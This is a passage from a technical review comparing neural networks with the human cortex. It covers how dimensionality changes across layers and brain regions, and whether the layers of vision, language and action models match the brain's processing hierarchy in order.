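The researchers varied the size of the random initial weights from 0.2 to 2.0 times a standard setting. At the standard setting, activity stays roughly the same size from layer to layer. At 0.2, each step shrinks it to a fifth, so it is about two million times smaller after the nine steps from the first hidden layer to the last. Almost nothing reaches the output, so training must rebuild the hidden weights, which puts the network in the rich regime. At 2.0, activity grows about 500-fold over the same steps, and small adjustments, mostly to the output weights, are enough to produce the right answers. This is the lazy regime. As the review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* explains,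 a random expansion of the inputs roughly preserves the similarities between them, so lazy hidden layers resemble the input.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) compared the lazy and rich regimes in a network with one nonlinear hidden layer. The network judged the horizontal position of a blob in one context and its vertical position in the other. Lazy networks represented both positions in both contexts and learned up to ten times faster. Rich networks suppressed the irrelevant position in each context and performed better when the input was noisy. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the hidden layer of rich networks, compared with nine in lazy networks.

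The same researchers scanned people who had learned an equivalent task, deciding whether to plant trees based on leaf density in one garden and branch density in another. In parts of prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate cortex, activity patterns were arranged as in rich networks, with the irrelevant feature suppressed. Early visual cortex kept information about both features in both gardens. This agrees with the first half of Ito and Murray's U, in which association cortex has fewer dimensions than visual cortex, but it isn't evidence about the rise toward motor cortex. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, one animal's activity fitted the rich arrangement well, but a single input feature dominated the other's.

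In Ito and Murray's networks, dimensionality fell and then rose across the layers only in the rich regime, most clearly at the smallest starting weights. In rich networks, successive layers became less like the visual parcel and then more like the motor parcel. In lazy networks, the layers continued to resemble the visual parcel until the output weights converted the patterns in a single step. Networks with five hidden layers gave similar results, both when each layer had its own weights and when the researchers used a different training algorithm.

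### The same function with two profiles

A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. Apart from a constant, the network computes Y = XM, where M is the single matrix W_in W_hid⁹ W_out. Converting visual patterns to motor patterns therefore doesn't require ten stages, and the dimensionality profile across the hidden layers depends on how training happens to divide M among them.

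Suppose a network with one hidden layer of two units has to copy two independent input features of equal variance to its output. It can pass both features on unchanged, or it can shrink the second to a tenth of its size on the way into the hidden layer and magnify it tenfold on the way out.

| Weights for the two features | Participation ratio: input | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1, then 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
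| 1 and 0.1, then 1 and 10 | 2 | 1.02 | 2 |

The two networks give identical outputs for every input, but dimensionality falls and then rises only in the second. The rise adds no new feature, because the hidden layer already contained the second one. A linear layer can't recover a direction that an earlier layer has removed entirely, so it can raise dimensionality only by evening out the variance among the directions that remain. The rich networks plausibly learned something like the second solution, since Ito and Murray found that rich training left the weights themselves low-dimensional.

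The researchers passed the patterns from both sessions through the trained networks and scored the layers in the same way as the parcels. A layer that filters out noise, meaning directions that do not repeat from session to session, will score higher for that reason alone, so part of the rise toward the output could also be a gain in reliability.

The choice of input and output also fixes much of the profile in advance, because both came from brain data at the ends of the U, where dimensionality is high. Training could only determine whether dimensionality would dip, stay level or bulge in between. Success at the training task also does not show that the motor parcel's activity derives from the visual parcel's. The 45 input patterns have 81 values each, and noisy patterns of this kind are almost certain to be linearly independent, so some linear map can turn them into any 45 motor patterns,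 including the real ones assigned to the wrong conditions. Training on such shuffled patterns would be an easy control. If the U remained, it would have little to do with how the two regions are related during tasks.

### How closely do the layers resemble the cortex?

Ito and Murray also compared content by measuring the similarity between the table for each layer and the table for each parcel. The average cosine was 0.42 for rich networks and 0.37 for lazy ones. The reported p-value for this small difference is below 10⁻³³ because the test averaged over the 24 people and then compared networks with different random starting weights. Ten times as many networks would roughly triple the t statistic of 15.28 without adding any participants. The test shows that rich networks would again have the higher average cosine if someone retrained them on the same scans, but not whether this would hold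 for new people. A comparison across participants could address that, since each person had their own set of networks.

When the researchers matched the ten layers, in order, to the ten groups of parcels along gradient 2, rich networks were closer to the brain in the last eight groups. Lazy networks were closer in the first two, which are mainly visual areas. Ito and Murray attribute this exception to the visual cortex's high dimensionality, since lazy layers also preserve high dimensionality.

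The whole result may arise simply because rich layers become less visual with depth. Every hidden layer of a lazy network still resembles the visual parcel that supplied its input, so lazy layers should match visual groups well and all other groups poorly. Rich layers move away from the visual patterns and toward the motor ones, which makes them match the nonvisual groups better than lazy layers do. For the sixth group of parcels, the analysis compares a rich sixth layer with a lazy sixth layer. It does not test whether the rich sixth layer matches the sixth group better than it matches the fourth or the ninth.

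### The opposite profile in image and language networks

Networks that learn a task without any brain data tend to have the reverse profile. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, examined 14 networks trained to recognize objects in photographs. They measured intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where a pattern lies on a surface that may be curved. Their estimator uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each of N points to its nearest and second-nearest neighbors:

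d ≈ N / Σ ln(r₂ / r₁)

In two dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbor is typically about 1.65 times as far away as its nearest. In 100 dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that the ratio is only about 1.01.

Intrinsic dimension rose in the early layers and then declined. In the two larger families of networks, it peaked at 100 to 120, a fifth to two-fifths of the way through the network. In the last hidden layer, measured over images of all categories, it was about 12 to 25. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94 between dimension and error rate).

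Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same expansion and compression in two image classifiers with two other estimators. They propose that early layers generate many features and later ones select the few that the answer depends on. The nonlinear step, ReLU, raised dimensionality by a factor of about 1.16 each time, and the weights did most of the compressing. Their mathematical analysis traces the compression to the way networks learn. Training on small random batches of examples makes the weights jitter. On average, jitter of variance σ² in the output weights adds a penalty to the error that training minimizes:

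L(σ) = L(0) + σ² Σ h²

where the sum runs over the squared activity of all hidden units for all examples. Activity along directions that the output ignores raises the penalty without reducing the error, so training gradually removes it.

Intrinsic dimension also peaks in language models. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, fed 20-token pieces of text to five models with 32 layers each. In four of them, intrinsic dimension was high from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20, and in the fifth from about layer 17 to 23. The peak was much lower when the tokens were in random order, and it was absent before training. The layers' patterns supported tests of grammar and meaning from roughly the peak onward. Cheng and colleagues therefore associate abstraction with high dimensionality, while Ito and Murray associate it with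 the low dimensionality of association cortex. Abstraction does not have to come with either, as the earlier section on measurement showed.

### Task, training or measure?

Some of the disagreement could come from how dimensionality is defined. An article in The Transmitter points out that neuroscience has no single definition, so the same activity can be both high- and low-dimensional. For example, points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one number gives the position on the circle, but a participation ratio of 2, because the circle extends equally in two directions. Ansuini and colleagues found a similar gap when they counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance, which is a linear measure like the participation ratio. In the last hidden layer of one network, the count was about 200, while the intrinsic dimension was about 18.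 Across layers, the linear measure had much the same profile in trained and untrained networks, so it did not show the rise and fall in intrinsic dimension that training had produced.

Later work makes it less likely that the measure explains everything. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer in nearly all common networks, because each layer stretches distances by no more than some fixed factor. The estimates rise anyway, so they must be picking up something else. Schulte and Rügamer found that across language and image networks the estimates closely follow the entropy of the eigenvalues. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

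entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ  participation ratio = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Entropy and the participation ratio are both large when the variance is spread evenly over many directions. If a network's entropy rises and then falls, its participation ratio will probably do the same, and the contrast with the human cortex would remain. The choice among nearest-neighbor estimators matters even less, since *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports the rise and fall with three of them in four image networks.

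The choice of which differences to measure probably matters more. Recanatesi and colleagues measured how images within one category differ, as did Ansuini and colleagues for most of their results. A classifier should give the same answer for every photograph of a cat, so these differences have to shrink toward the output. Ito and Murray averaged all the trials of each condition and measured how the 45 averages differ. Those differences don't have to shrink toward motor cortex, because different tasks call for different movements. The same system could therefore show compression by one measure and expansion by the other. This doesn't explain the language model results, because Cheng and colleagues compared thousands of unrelated pieces of text.

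The early rise in dimensionality in image networks depends partly on the images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes how a surface greatly stretched along one coordinate appears one-dimensional, so a layer that removes the stretching will seem to add dimensions. Overall brightness could be such a coordinate in photographs. In the paper's networks trained on artificial data with a built-in hierarchy, dimensionality fell steadily from the first layer to the last.

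Dimensionality can also rise and then fall in brain recordings, as it does in the networks. *Prune and distill* (2022) used Ansuini and colleagues' estimator on recordings of neurons in four visual areas of rats viewing objects. Dimensionality rose from the primary visual cortex to the third area and fell in the fourth. The researchers link the rise to the loss of low-level information such as brightness and contrast. The rat and human results therefore differ in much the same way as the network and human results do, but this is not a reason to conclude that rats process information in the opposite order. The rat study recorded neurons in part of the visual system and used objects as its conditions, while Ito and Murray scanned voxels across the whole cortex and used tasks.

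The goal of training also seems to affect dimensionality. *Why all roads don’t lead to Rome* reports that the eigenvalues in most human visual areas follow a power law, with no particular number of dimensions standing out, but that some higher areas depart from it. Networks trained on unlabeled images also followed a power law until the researchers trained them further on a specific task.

Ito and Murray directly varied only the training regime, which clearly changed the profile in their networks. That doesn't show that regime separates the cortex from image classifiers, because the classifiers also had nonlinear units, different inputs and a different goal. The missing experiment is to train a nonlinear network on the 26 tasks themselves, from pictures and words to button presses, with no brain data as input or output. If rich training produced a U-shaped dimensionality profile in such a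 network, across the same 45 conditions and scored in the same way, the resemblance would be much harder to dismiss.

### An explanation from the brain's connections

Another approach uses the brain's wiring instead of a trained network. In *Bridging multitask representational geometry and intrinsic connectivity in the human brain*, Chakravarthula, Tzalavras and colleagues predicted the activity of each point in a region by adding up the activity of points in other regions, weighted by the strength of their resting-state connections to it. The predicted patterns for 96 conditions from the same task battery reproduced the fall and rise along gradient 2. This shows that fixed connections can generate the U shape without any training on the tasks, but it is not an independent replication, because the 18 people came from the same dataset.

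The researchers suspected that dimensionality falls where many connections converge on one region. They compared the total connection strength of a region's points with that of the points feeding into it. This measure of convergence was highest in the middle of gradient 2, where dimensionality is lowest, but its correlation with the amount of compression was only 0.16.

A 2025 paper from the group, *Network geometry shapes multi-task representational transformations across human cortex*, examined the dimensionality of the connections themselves, using scans of people doing 16 tasks. This should matter because, as the two-feature network above shows, connections that transmit one direction strongly and the rest weakly produce patterns that spread mainly along that direction, whatever the source region contains. The researchers found that low-dimensional connectivity between regions was associated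 with compression, and high-dimensional connectivity with expansion. In nearly all regions, passing activity through the connections made it resemble the target region more than the sources. Regions with low-dimensional connections responded more similarly across tasks, while those with high-dimensional connections coded specific combinations of task features.

This account fits the cortex better than a stack of layers does in one respect, because a region can receive input from many others at once. But resting-state correlations have no direction, so predicting motor activity well from all other regions doesn't show that signals reached motor regions through association cortex. Regions with noisy signals also tend to have weaker estimated connections and less reliable task patterns, so signal quality could link the two measures here as well.

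Connections within a region matter too. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analyzed recordings from more than 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice that were looking at a blank screen. They rewrote the participation ratio for N neurons as

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v describes how unequal the neurons' variances are, m is the average covariance between pairs of neurons, and s is how widely those covariances vary, all relative to the average variance. If m is 0 and s is 0.1, the ratio can never exceed 100, however many neurons there are. In the recordings, s mattered far more than m, and the researchers used models to attribute its size to strong connections among neighboring neurons. Dimensionality also changed within the same areas when the animals' state of activity changed,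 for example when they began to run. An area's place in a hierarchy stays the same during such a change, so something else must also affect its dimensionality.

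## Do networks trained on images, language or action line up with the brain by depth?

Ito and Murray trained their networks on brain activity. Most researchers who compare networks with brains instead take a network that has learned to recognize images or predict words without any brain data, show the same images or text to the network and to people in a scanner, and find the layer that best predicts each brain region's activity. If early layers best predict early regions and late layers best predict late regions, the order of the layers matches the order of the regions in the brain.

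Nearly all of this work concerns vision. The brain regions are ordered from V1, the primary visual cortex, usually to the temporal or frontal lobe. A match can support a low-to-high order, or the first part of a sensory-to-motor order, but it doesn't cover the motor end.

### How a region gets its best layer

The usual tool is an encoding model, a regression that predicts brain activity from the activity of one layer. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per unit in the layer, and let Y be a table with one row per image and one column per voxel. The regression looks for the weights W that minimize

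‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, because a layer can have more units than there are images, and without a penalty the regression would fit the noise. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ, by testing which value best predicts data left out of the fit. They then predict the responses to new images and correlate the predictions with the measured responses. They repeat this for every layer and assign each region the layer with the highest correlation.

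The comparing network from the two-light example shows what this procedure detects. Suppose voxel A responds only when the left light is on and the right light is off, and voxel B responds whenever exactly one light is on. The table gives the correlation, without noise, between each voxel's responses in the four conditions and the best linear prediction of those responses from each stage.

| Stage | Voxel A | Voxel B |
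|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.82 | 0 |
| First hidden layer | 1 | 1 |
| Second hidden layer | 0.58 | 1 |

Voxel A clearly belongs with the first hidden layer. Both layers predict voxel B equally well, even though its response is exactly what the second layer computes. The second layer adds the two units of the first, and a regression on those units can do the same addition. With real data, a little noise would break the tie, so the best-predicting layer is more informative when the others predict much worse.

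Some researchers, including Ito and Murray, compare similarity tables instead of running the regression. With either method, testing for order also requires checking whether the best layer gets deeper from region to region. A network could have an excellent overall fit but no order if the same layer best predicted every region.

### The first matches in vision

In 2015 Umut Güçlü and Marcel van Gerven reported that early layers of an image-recognition network best predicted responses in early areas of the ventral stream, and later layers best predicted those in later areas. The ventral stream is the series of visual areas that supports object recognition, running from V1, in the occipital lobe at the back of the brain, to the temporal lobe. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, used similarity tables and found a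 similar order. The low layers of their eight-layer network resembled only regions in the occipital lobe. The high layers resembled regions further forward, in both the ventral stream and the dorsal stream, which runs up to the parietal lobe and helps guide movement.

Other groups have found this order many times. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, a 2024 review, notes that the order roughly agrees with Felleman and Van Essen's anatomical diagram. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex*, also from 2024, reported it again for AlexNet, an influential eight-layer network from 2012. The basic finding is well established for simple image-recognition networks and the ventral stream, but researchers still dispute how general it is and what it means.

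### More accurate networks match the order less well

If layers match visual areas because both use a good method for recognizing objects, networks that recognize objects better should match the order of those areas more closely. *Brain hierarchy score* (Nonaka, Majima and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 29 networks, using brain scans of three people who had viewed 1,250 photographs. The study divided the ventral stream into five regions: V1, V2, V3, V4 and a combined higher visual cortex.

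Their score averages two rank correlations between layer number and region number, each of which is 1 if one number always rises with the other. For the first, they found the network layer that best predicted each voxel. For the second, they found the brain region that best predicted each network unit. To compare shallow and deep networks fairly, they used the first layer, the last layer and three randomly chosen layers in between, and averaged over 10,000 random choices. Predicting one person's voxels from another person's gave a score of 0.59, which they treat as the upper limit.

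| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test | Hierarchy score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57% | 0.42 |
| Inception-v1 | 70% | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152-v2 | 78% | 0.14 |
| NASNet-Large | 83% | 0.17 |

Across all 29 networks, the score for how closely a network's layers follow the brain's order fell as accuracy rose (r = −0.73). But the more accurate networks were better at predicting the activity of individual regions; accuracy correlated with prediction at 0.76 for V4 and 0.68 for higher visual cortex. Predicting brain activity well is therefore no evidence that a network's layers follow the brain's order.

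Nonaka and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the networks are built. ResNet and several other networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's activity past the next layers unchanged, so late layers still contain units that resemble early visual areas. Inception networks run filters of different sizes side by side, so a single layer contains several kinds of units. AlexNet and its relatives have neither feature and end with fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer and so from the whole image.

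The researchers also trained modified networks to test these explanations. AlexNet scored highest with two fully connected layers, and widening the filters in a late layer raised the score of a similar network. Adding skip connections or parallel filters lowered the score slightly. Among the 29 existing networks, deeper ones tended to score lower (r = −0.47), but adding layers to a single design usually raised its score. The negative correlation probably arose because most of the very deep networks also had skip connections.

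Even a high score describes only part of each network, because the researchers left out the units that no brain region could predict above chance, which made up 43% of units on average. The score also depends on how the brain regions are ordered. When the researchers divided the same stretch of visual cortex by position on gradient 1, the average score fell to 0.04 with five regions and 0.02 with ten. A resting-state gradient can therefore be a reasonable guide to the cortex as a whole and still miss the order of areas within a single system, such as V1 to V4.

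### What happens when brain activity runs the network

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, object that predicting a brain region's activity from a layer doesn't show that the two do the same job. Much of the activity they share may have nothing to do with recognizing the object. Sexton and Love argue that if a layer corresponds to V4, the network should still recognize the object when V4's activity replaces the layer's.

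Sexton and Love fitted a linear map from brain activity to the activity of a chosen network layer. They then applied the map to brain activity for images not used in the fit, and ran the network's later layers on the result, without giving the network the images themselves.

They did this with VGG-16, a simple network without skip connections, and three sets of recordings: two from human scans and one from neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. In all three, every region worked best when they fed its activity into a late layer. This was true even of V1. An ordinary encoding analysis of the macaque recordings gave the usual result, with early layers matching V4 and late layers matching inferior temporal cortex. The same data can therefore show layers and brain regions matching in order or not, depending on the test.

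Sexton and Love suggest that later areas send information about the object back to earlier ones. Most activity in V4 would then reflect simple image features, which an encoding model picks up, while a small part reflects the object's category, which is all the network needs. The timing of the macaque recordings fits this account. Overall firing in V4 at first helped predict later firing in inferior temporal cortex, but for information about the object, the influence initially ran from inferior temporal cortex to V4. *High-level visual prediction errors in early visual cortex* also supports the idea of feedback. It matched early visual cortex to early layers, but also found that this region responds to violations of high-level expectations.

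A less interesting explanation is that early layers need much finer detail than brain recordings provide, whereas a late layer needs only rough information about the object. Sexton and Love tested this by replacing the brain activity with a compressed version of the image's pixels, using 1,200 numbers per image. The earliest layers then worked best, so the method doesn't inherently favor late ones. They also found that noise added to a layer shrinks as it passes through later layers. But compressed pixels contain no measurement noise, and brain scans contain a lot of it, so early layers may still have been at a disadvantage. The experiment is good evidence that V1 carries information about object categories, but weaker evidence that V1 corresponds to a late layer.

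St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks to predict scans of V1 to V4 directly. One network had a single path for all four areas, and another had a separate branch for each. Both could have learned a hierarchy, but only the single-path network did, and the branched network still predicted the activity accurately. A hierarchy is therefore not necessary for predicting these four areas. Ordinary networks may line up with them partly because they have only one path, which forces them to produce the features for one area on the way to those for the next.

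### Layer order in space and time

Many recent networks are transformers, which differ from both AlexNet and the small networks in the previous sections. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention combines information across patches, in proportions that depend on the image. The layer then adds its results to the numbers it received instead of replacing them. Signals still travel only from earlier layers to later ones, so a single pass is feedforward. But even the first layer can combine information from the whole image, and traces of early activity can persist to the last layer. Adding results in this way is a form of skip connection, the feature that lowered scores in Nonaka's experiments, so transformers are a demanding test of whether network depth matches the brain's hierarchy.

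In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) ran this test on DINOv3, a family of vision transformers from Meta that learn from images without labels. The largest has 7 billion weights and 40 layers. The researchers used brain scans of eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes. For each brain region, they found which of 22 layers best predicted its activity, then compared that layer's depth with the region's straight-line distance from V1.

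Shallow layers tended to predict V1 best, and deep layers tended to predict prefrontal regions best. The correlation between a region's distance from V1 and the depth of its best-predicting layer was 0.38, so distance accounts for about 14% of the variation in best layer. The researchers call this distance a coarse stand-in for the cortical hierarchy. It also places motor cortex between visual and prefrontal cortex. The correlation therefore measures how well layer order matches a back-to-front order in the brain, and a network whose last layers resembled motor cortex would score lower.

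The evidence from timing is stronger. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. Four people had viewed 22,500 images. Predictions first rose above chance about 70 milliseconds after an image appeared, and deeper layers best predicted later activity. The paper gives the correlation between depth and time as 0.96 in its text and 0.84 beneath the graph, both of which are high. This result doesn't depend on ranking brain regions beforehand, but it also doesn't show where the late activity occurs. Some of it could come from early visual areas that are still active or have received feedback.

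Raugel's team also trained the networks from scratch, which let them follow how the match developed. Besides the two orders, they tracked the average correlation between predicted and measured activity across all voxels.

| Measure | Value after training | Share of training needed to reach half that value |
|---|---|---|
| Match between depth and time | 0.96 | 0.7% |
| Average prediction of brain activity | 0.09 | 2% |
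| Match between depth and distance from V1 | 0.40 | 4% |

Before training, the average prediction was 0.03, and both order measures were negative. The deepest layers of an untrained network best predicted the earliest brain responses. Depth alone therefore does not produce the brain's order, and training reverses the order the network starts with.

Predictions for V1 and V2 also reached half their final accuracy sooner in training than those for prefrontal regions. Across regions, this half-time correlated with distance from V1 (r = 0.91). It was also longer in regions that expand more between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88), have thicker cortex (r = 0.77), change their activity more slowly (r = 0.71) and contain less myelin (r = −0.85). The researchers suggest that training may mimic some of the brain's development. But these properties tend to change together from sensory to association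 cortex, so the five correlations are much closer to one piece of evidence than to five. All the brain data also came from adults.

To separate the effects of size and experience, the team varied one at a time. Increasing the network from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the average prediction score from 0.096 to 0.107, with the largest gains in prefrontal regions. The two order measures also improved, though less regularly. To test experience, the team trained three copies of the same network on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more like the brain on every measure, and the copy trained on everyday photographs scored highest on each.

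A network trained without images of streets or faces can still develop some of the brain's order. Features common to most images, such as edges and textures, may be enough to produce part of it. Raugel's team found that larger networks matched the brain's order more closely, whereas Nonaka's team found that better networks matched it less closely. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Nonaka's team compared networks with very different designs, while Raugel's team enlarged a single design. The two teams also used different brain orders, one confined to the ventral stream and the other extending to prefrontal cortex.

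### The backward pass does not follow

Most networks learn by backpropagation. After the forward pass from input to output, the training program measures the error and works backward from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each layer would alter the error. These quantities are called gradients, but they are unrelated to gradients 1 and 2 of the cortex. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain learns in a similar way. If it does, each brain area might carry the error signals of the layer it matches in the forward pass.

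In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small, 12-layer version of DINOv3. They fitted one set of encoding models to each layer's activity in the forward pass and another to its error signals in the backward pass. Among the third of regions that the network predicted best, activity in deeper layers tended to best predict regions farther from V1, much as before (r = 0.35). The error signals showed a weak trend in the opposite direction (r = −0.27, p = 0.04), with those from deep layers best predicting early visual areas.

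The timing didn't fit backpropagation either. Backpropagation runs from the last layer to the first, so the error signals of deep layers should have predicted brain activity earlier than those of shallow layers. Instead, the error signals from all layers predicted it best at the same time, as did the last layer's activations in the forward pass.

Adding the error signals to the forward activity improved predictions of brain activity, mostly in later visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. The researchers found that error signals from all eight vision networks they examined, including convolutional networks and networks trained on images with captions, predicted brain activity. They also report similar patterns in space and time when they combined the eight networks.

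The forward result is only a partial replication of the 2025 study, because it uses the same eight people's scans and the same family of networks. The backward result is limited because the error signals come from the network's training goal, while the people in the scanner were trying to recognize repeated pictures. Their brains may have had quite different errors to correct, or few errors. The study therefore can't rule out backpropagation in the brain, but it does provide a case in which the network's forward activity matches the brain's order and the signals that train it do not.

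### One starting point, two destinations

Ordering regions by distance from V1 puts them all in a single line. In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) looked for a more complicated arrangement in the same eight-person dataset. They divided the cortex into the 360 parcels of the Glasser atlas and compared each parcel's similarity table with those from the layers of 37 vision and language models.

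Three groups of parcels had especially consistent patterns from person to person, and vision models matched each group differently:

| Group of parcels | What its patterns mainly distinguish | Best-matching depth in vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex (V1 to V4) | simple visual features | shallow layers |
| Ventral group, near the hippocampus | wide scenes from close views of objects | a broad range of layers |
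| Lateral group, on the side of the brain | people and animals from everything else | the deepest layers |

On a map of the whole cortex, the best layer still grew deeper from back to front. But when the researchers linked parcels with similar patterns, they found two routes out of early visual cortex, one to the ventral group and one to the lateral group. A single depth number hides this split and fits the ventral group badly, since no one layer stands out there. The researchers drew the arrows along each route from parcels with shallow best layers to parcels with deep ones, so the arrows are not independent evidence that signals travel that way.

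The lateral group's closer match to deep layers depends partly on the images used, about 65% of which contained people or animals. When Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla removed the main dimension of the lateral group's patterns, which separates images with people or animals from the rest, agreement between participants fell by 30% in that group. The equivalent step lowered agreement by 8% in early visual cortex and 4% in the ventral group. Deep layers of vision models may match the lateral group largely because they also separate images with people or animals from the rest.

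Two smaller datasets support this reading. The two routes reappeared in scans of four people who viewed similar natural scenes, although the differences between layers were smaller. They did not reappear in scans of three people who saw pictures of single objects with little background. Both datasets showed the same shallow-to-deep ordering of the three groups, but it was much less distinct for single objects. A map of best layers could therefore change with the images people view.

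In a much larger comparison, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with scans from the same dataset. The average similarity between vision models and the brain rose with depth and was highest in the last three-eighths of the layers. In language models, which read captions of the images, it peaked in the middle layers. These results show which layers resemble the brain most overall. They don't show whether the best-matching layer changes from one brain region to the next, so they can't establish whether layers and regions follow the same order.

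### Language: a sequence in time without a stable map

Language models are transformers too. Models such as GPT-2 predict the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far. Each prediction is a single feedforward pass, but when the model writes, each new word becomes part of the input for the next pass. BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. All of these models receive words that a program has already identified, whereas a person listening to a story first has to extract the words from sound. The models therefore have no layers that correspond to the earliest stages in auditory cortex.

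Several groups have nevertheless reported a match with depth. In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues used electrodes on the surface of the brain to record people listening to a 30-minute story. Deeper layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2 corresponded to later brain activity, particularly in Broca's area, a language region in the frontal lobe. In 2024 Gavin Mischler and colleagues compared the layers of several language models of similar size with recordings from inside the skull, and related the best-matching layers to distance from primary auditory cortex. Models that did better on language tests followed the brain's order more closely. This is the reverse of Nonaka's finding for vision, though the language models were much more alike in design than Nonaka's 29 networks.

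Brain scans have also shown a partial hierarchy. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, in which the middle layers of BERT best predicted primary auditory cortex and deeper layers best predicted language regions in the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. The progression started in the middle of the network, perhaps because no layer corresponds to the processing of sound.

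Yang, He and colleagues then tested the idea across the whole brain and in three languages. They used scans of 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about an hour and a half. They predicted activity in each of 416 brain regions from the 12 layers of a multilingual version of BERT, and tested the predictions on each of the story's nine parts in turn after fitting them on the other eight.

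The model predicted activity in many of the same regions in all three languages, but depth made little difference. For most pairs of layers, prediction accuracy did not differ significantly in most regions. The best layer did not progress consistently from sensory to association cortex. For example, the earliest layers did best in part of the temporal lobe for Mandarin, in frontal regions for English and in occipital regions for French. The layers did differ from one another, becoming steadily less similar the farther apart they were.

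The researchers repeated the layer comparison in English with two models that predict the next word. The differences between layers were similarly small in GPT-2. They were clearer in some regions with Mistral, a larger model, but again there was no progression from sensory to higher areas.

One explanation is that all the layers preserve the meanings of individual words, and that this is mostly what the scans measure. FastText, a much simpler program that gives each word the same numbers whatever the context, predicted brain activity slightly better than the multilingual BERT did. Context still helped, though. When BERT's input and last layers were compared directly, the last layer added predictive information in 46 of the 416 regions, while the input layer added nothing significant beyond the last one. The dimensionality of the layers didn't explain the predictions, because it peaked at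 the tenth layer and prediction accuracy followed a different curve.

This negative result calls for caution, partly because the correlations were very small. The highest average, in the default-mode network, was only 0.038, and differences between layers are hard to detect when every layer predicts so little. The researchers also gave BERT only the current sentence, about 15 words on average. If deep layers match higher regions because they combine information over long stretches of text, a single sentence gives them little to combine. The researchers chose this length because some earlier studies had found that short contexts predict brain activity better, but repeating the test with several lengths would show how much the choice matters.

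The two sets of findings are also compatible. Goldstein's team found an order in time, over fractions of a second, and much of it within individual regions. Yang and He's team looked for an order in space, using a scanner whose signal lags by seconds. Each language region could go through steps in an order that resembles the order of the layers, without those steps being arranged in sequence across the cortex. Mischler's result is harder to reconcile because it concerns distance from auditory cortex. It would be worth testing directly, using the same story, the same models and both kinds of recording.

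Scans of people looking at pictures also provide little support for a spatial order in language models. In Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla's study, models that read captions of the images resembled mainly the lateral group of parcels. The resemblance was already present in the first layer, rose quickly and then leveled off. Across models, its strength in the first layer closely predicted the level it eventually reached (r = 0.97). Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla point out that a caption already describes the scene in abstract terms, so a language model doesn't have to repeat the steps the visual system takes to reach such a description.

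### Action: the closest test has barely begun

A network that turns images into movements would allow the most direct comparison with a sensory-to-motor order. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review, notes that large-scale comparisons have been confined to the ventral stream because researchers already had image-recognition networks to work with. The dorsal stream has received less attention. *STSBench*, which presents a collection of recordings from monkeys, describes work by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, who compared a network trained to estimate a viewer's own motion with one trained to recognize actions in videos. They concluded that the dorsal stream is optimized for estimating self-motion. However, they compared training goals, and neither network produced movement.

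In 2021, Logan Cross and colleagues compared brain activity with a network that plays video games. The network takes the image on the screen as input and estimates how valuable each possible move would be. People played three Atari games in a scanner, and the network's hidden layers resembled activity along the dorsal visual pathway and into the posterior parietal cortex, which helps turn what a person sees into movement. Unlike the image-recognition studies, this comparison covers much of the route from vision to action. But the central finding, that the hidden layers fit a broad sensorimotor network in the brain, doesn't establish that successive layers match successive regions up to motor cortex. The model also doesn't produce the muscle commands needed to make a move.

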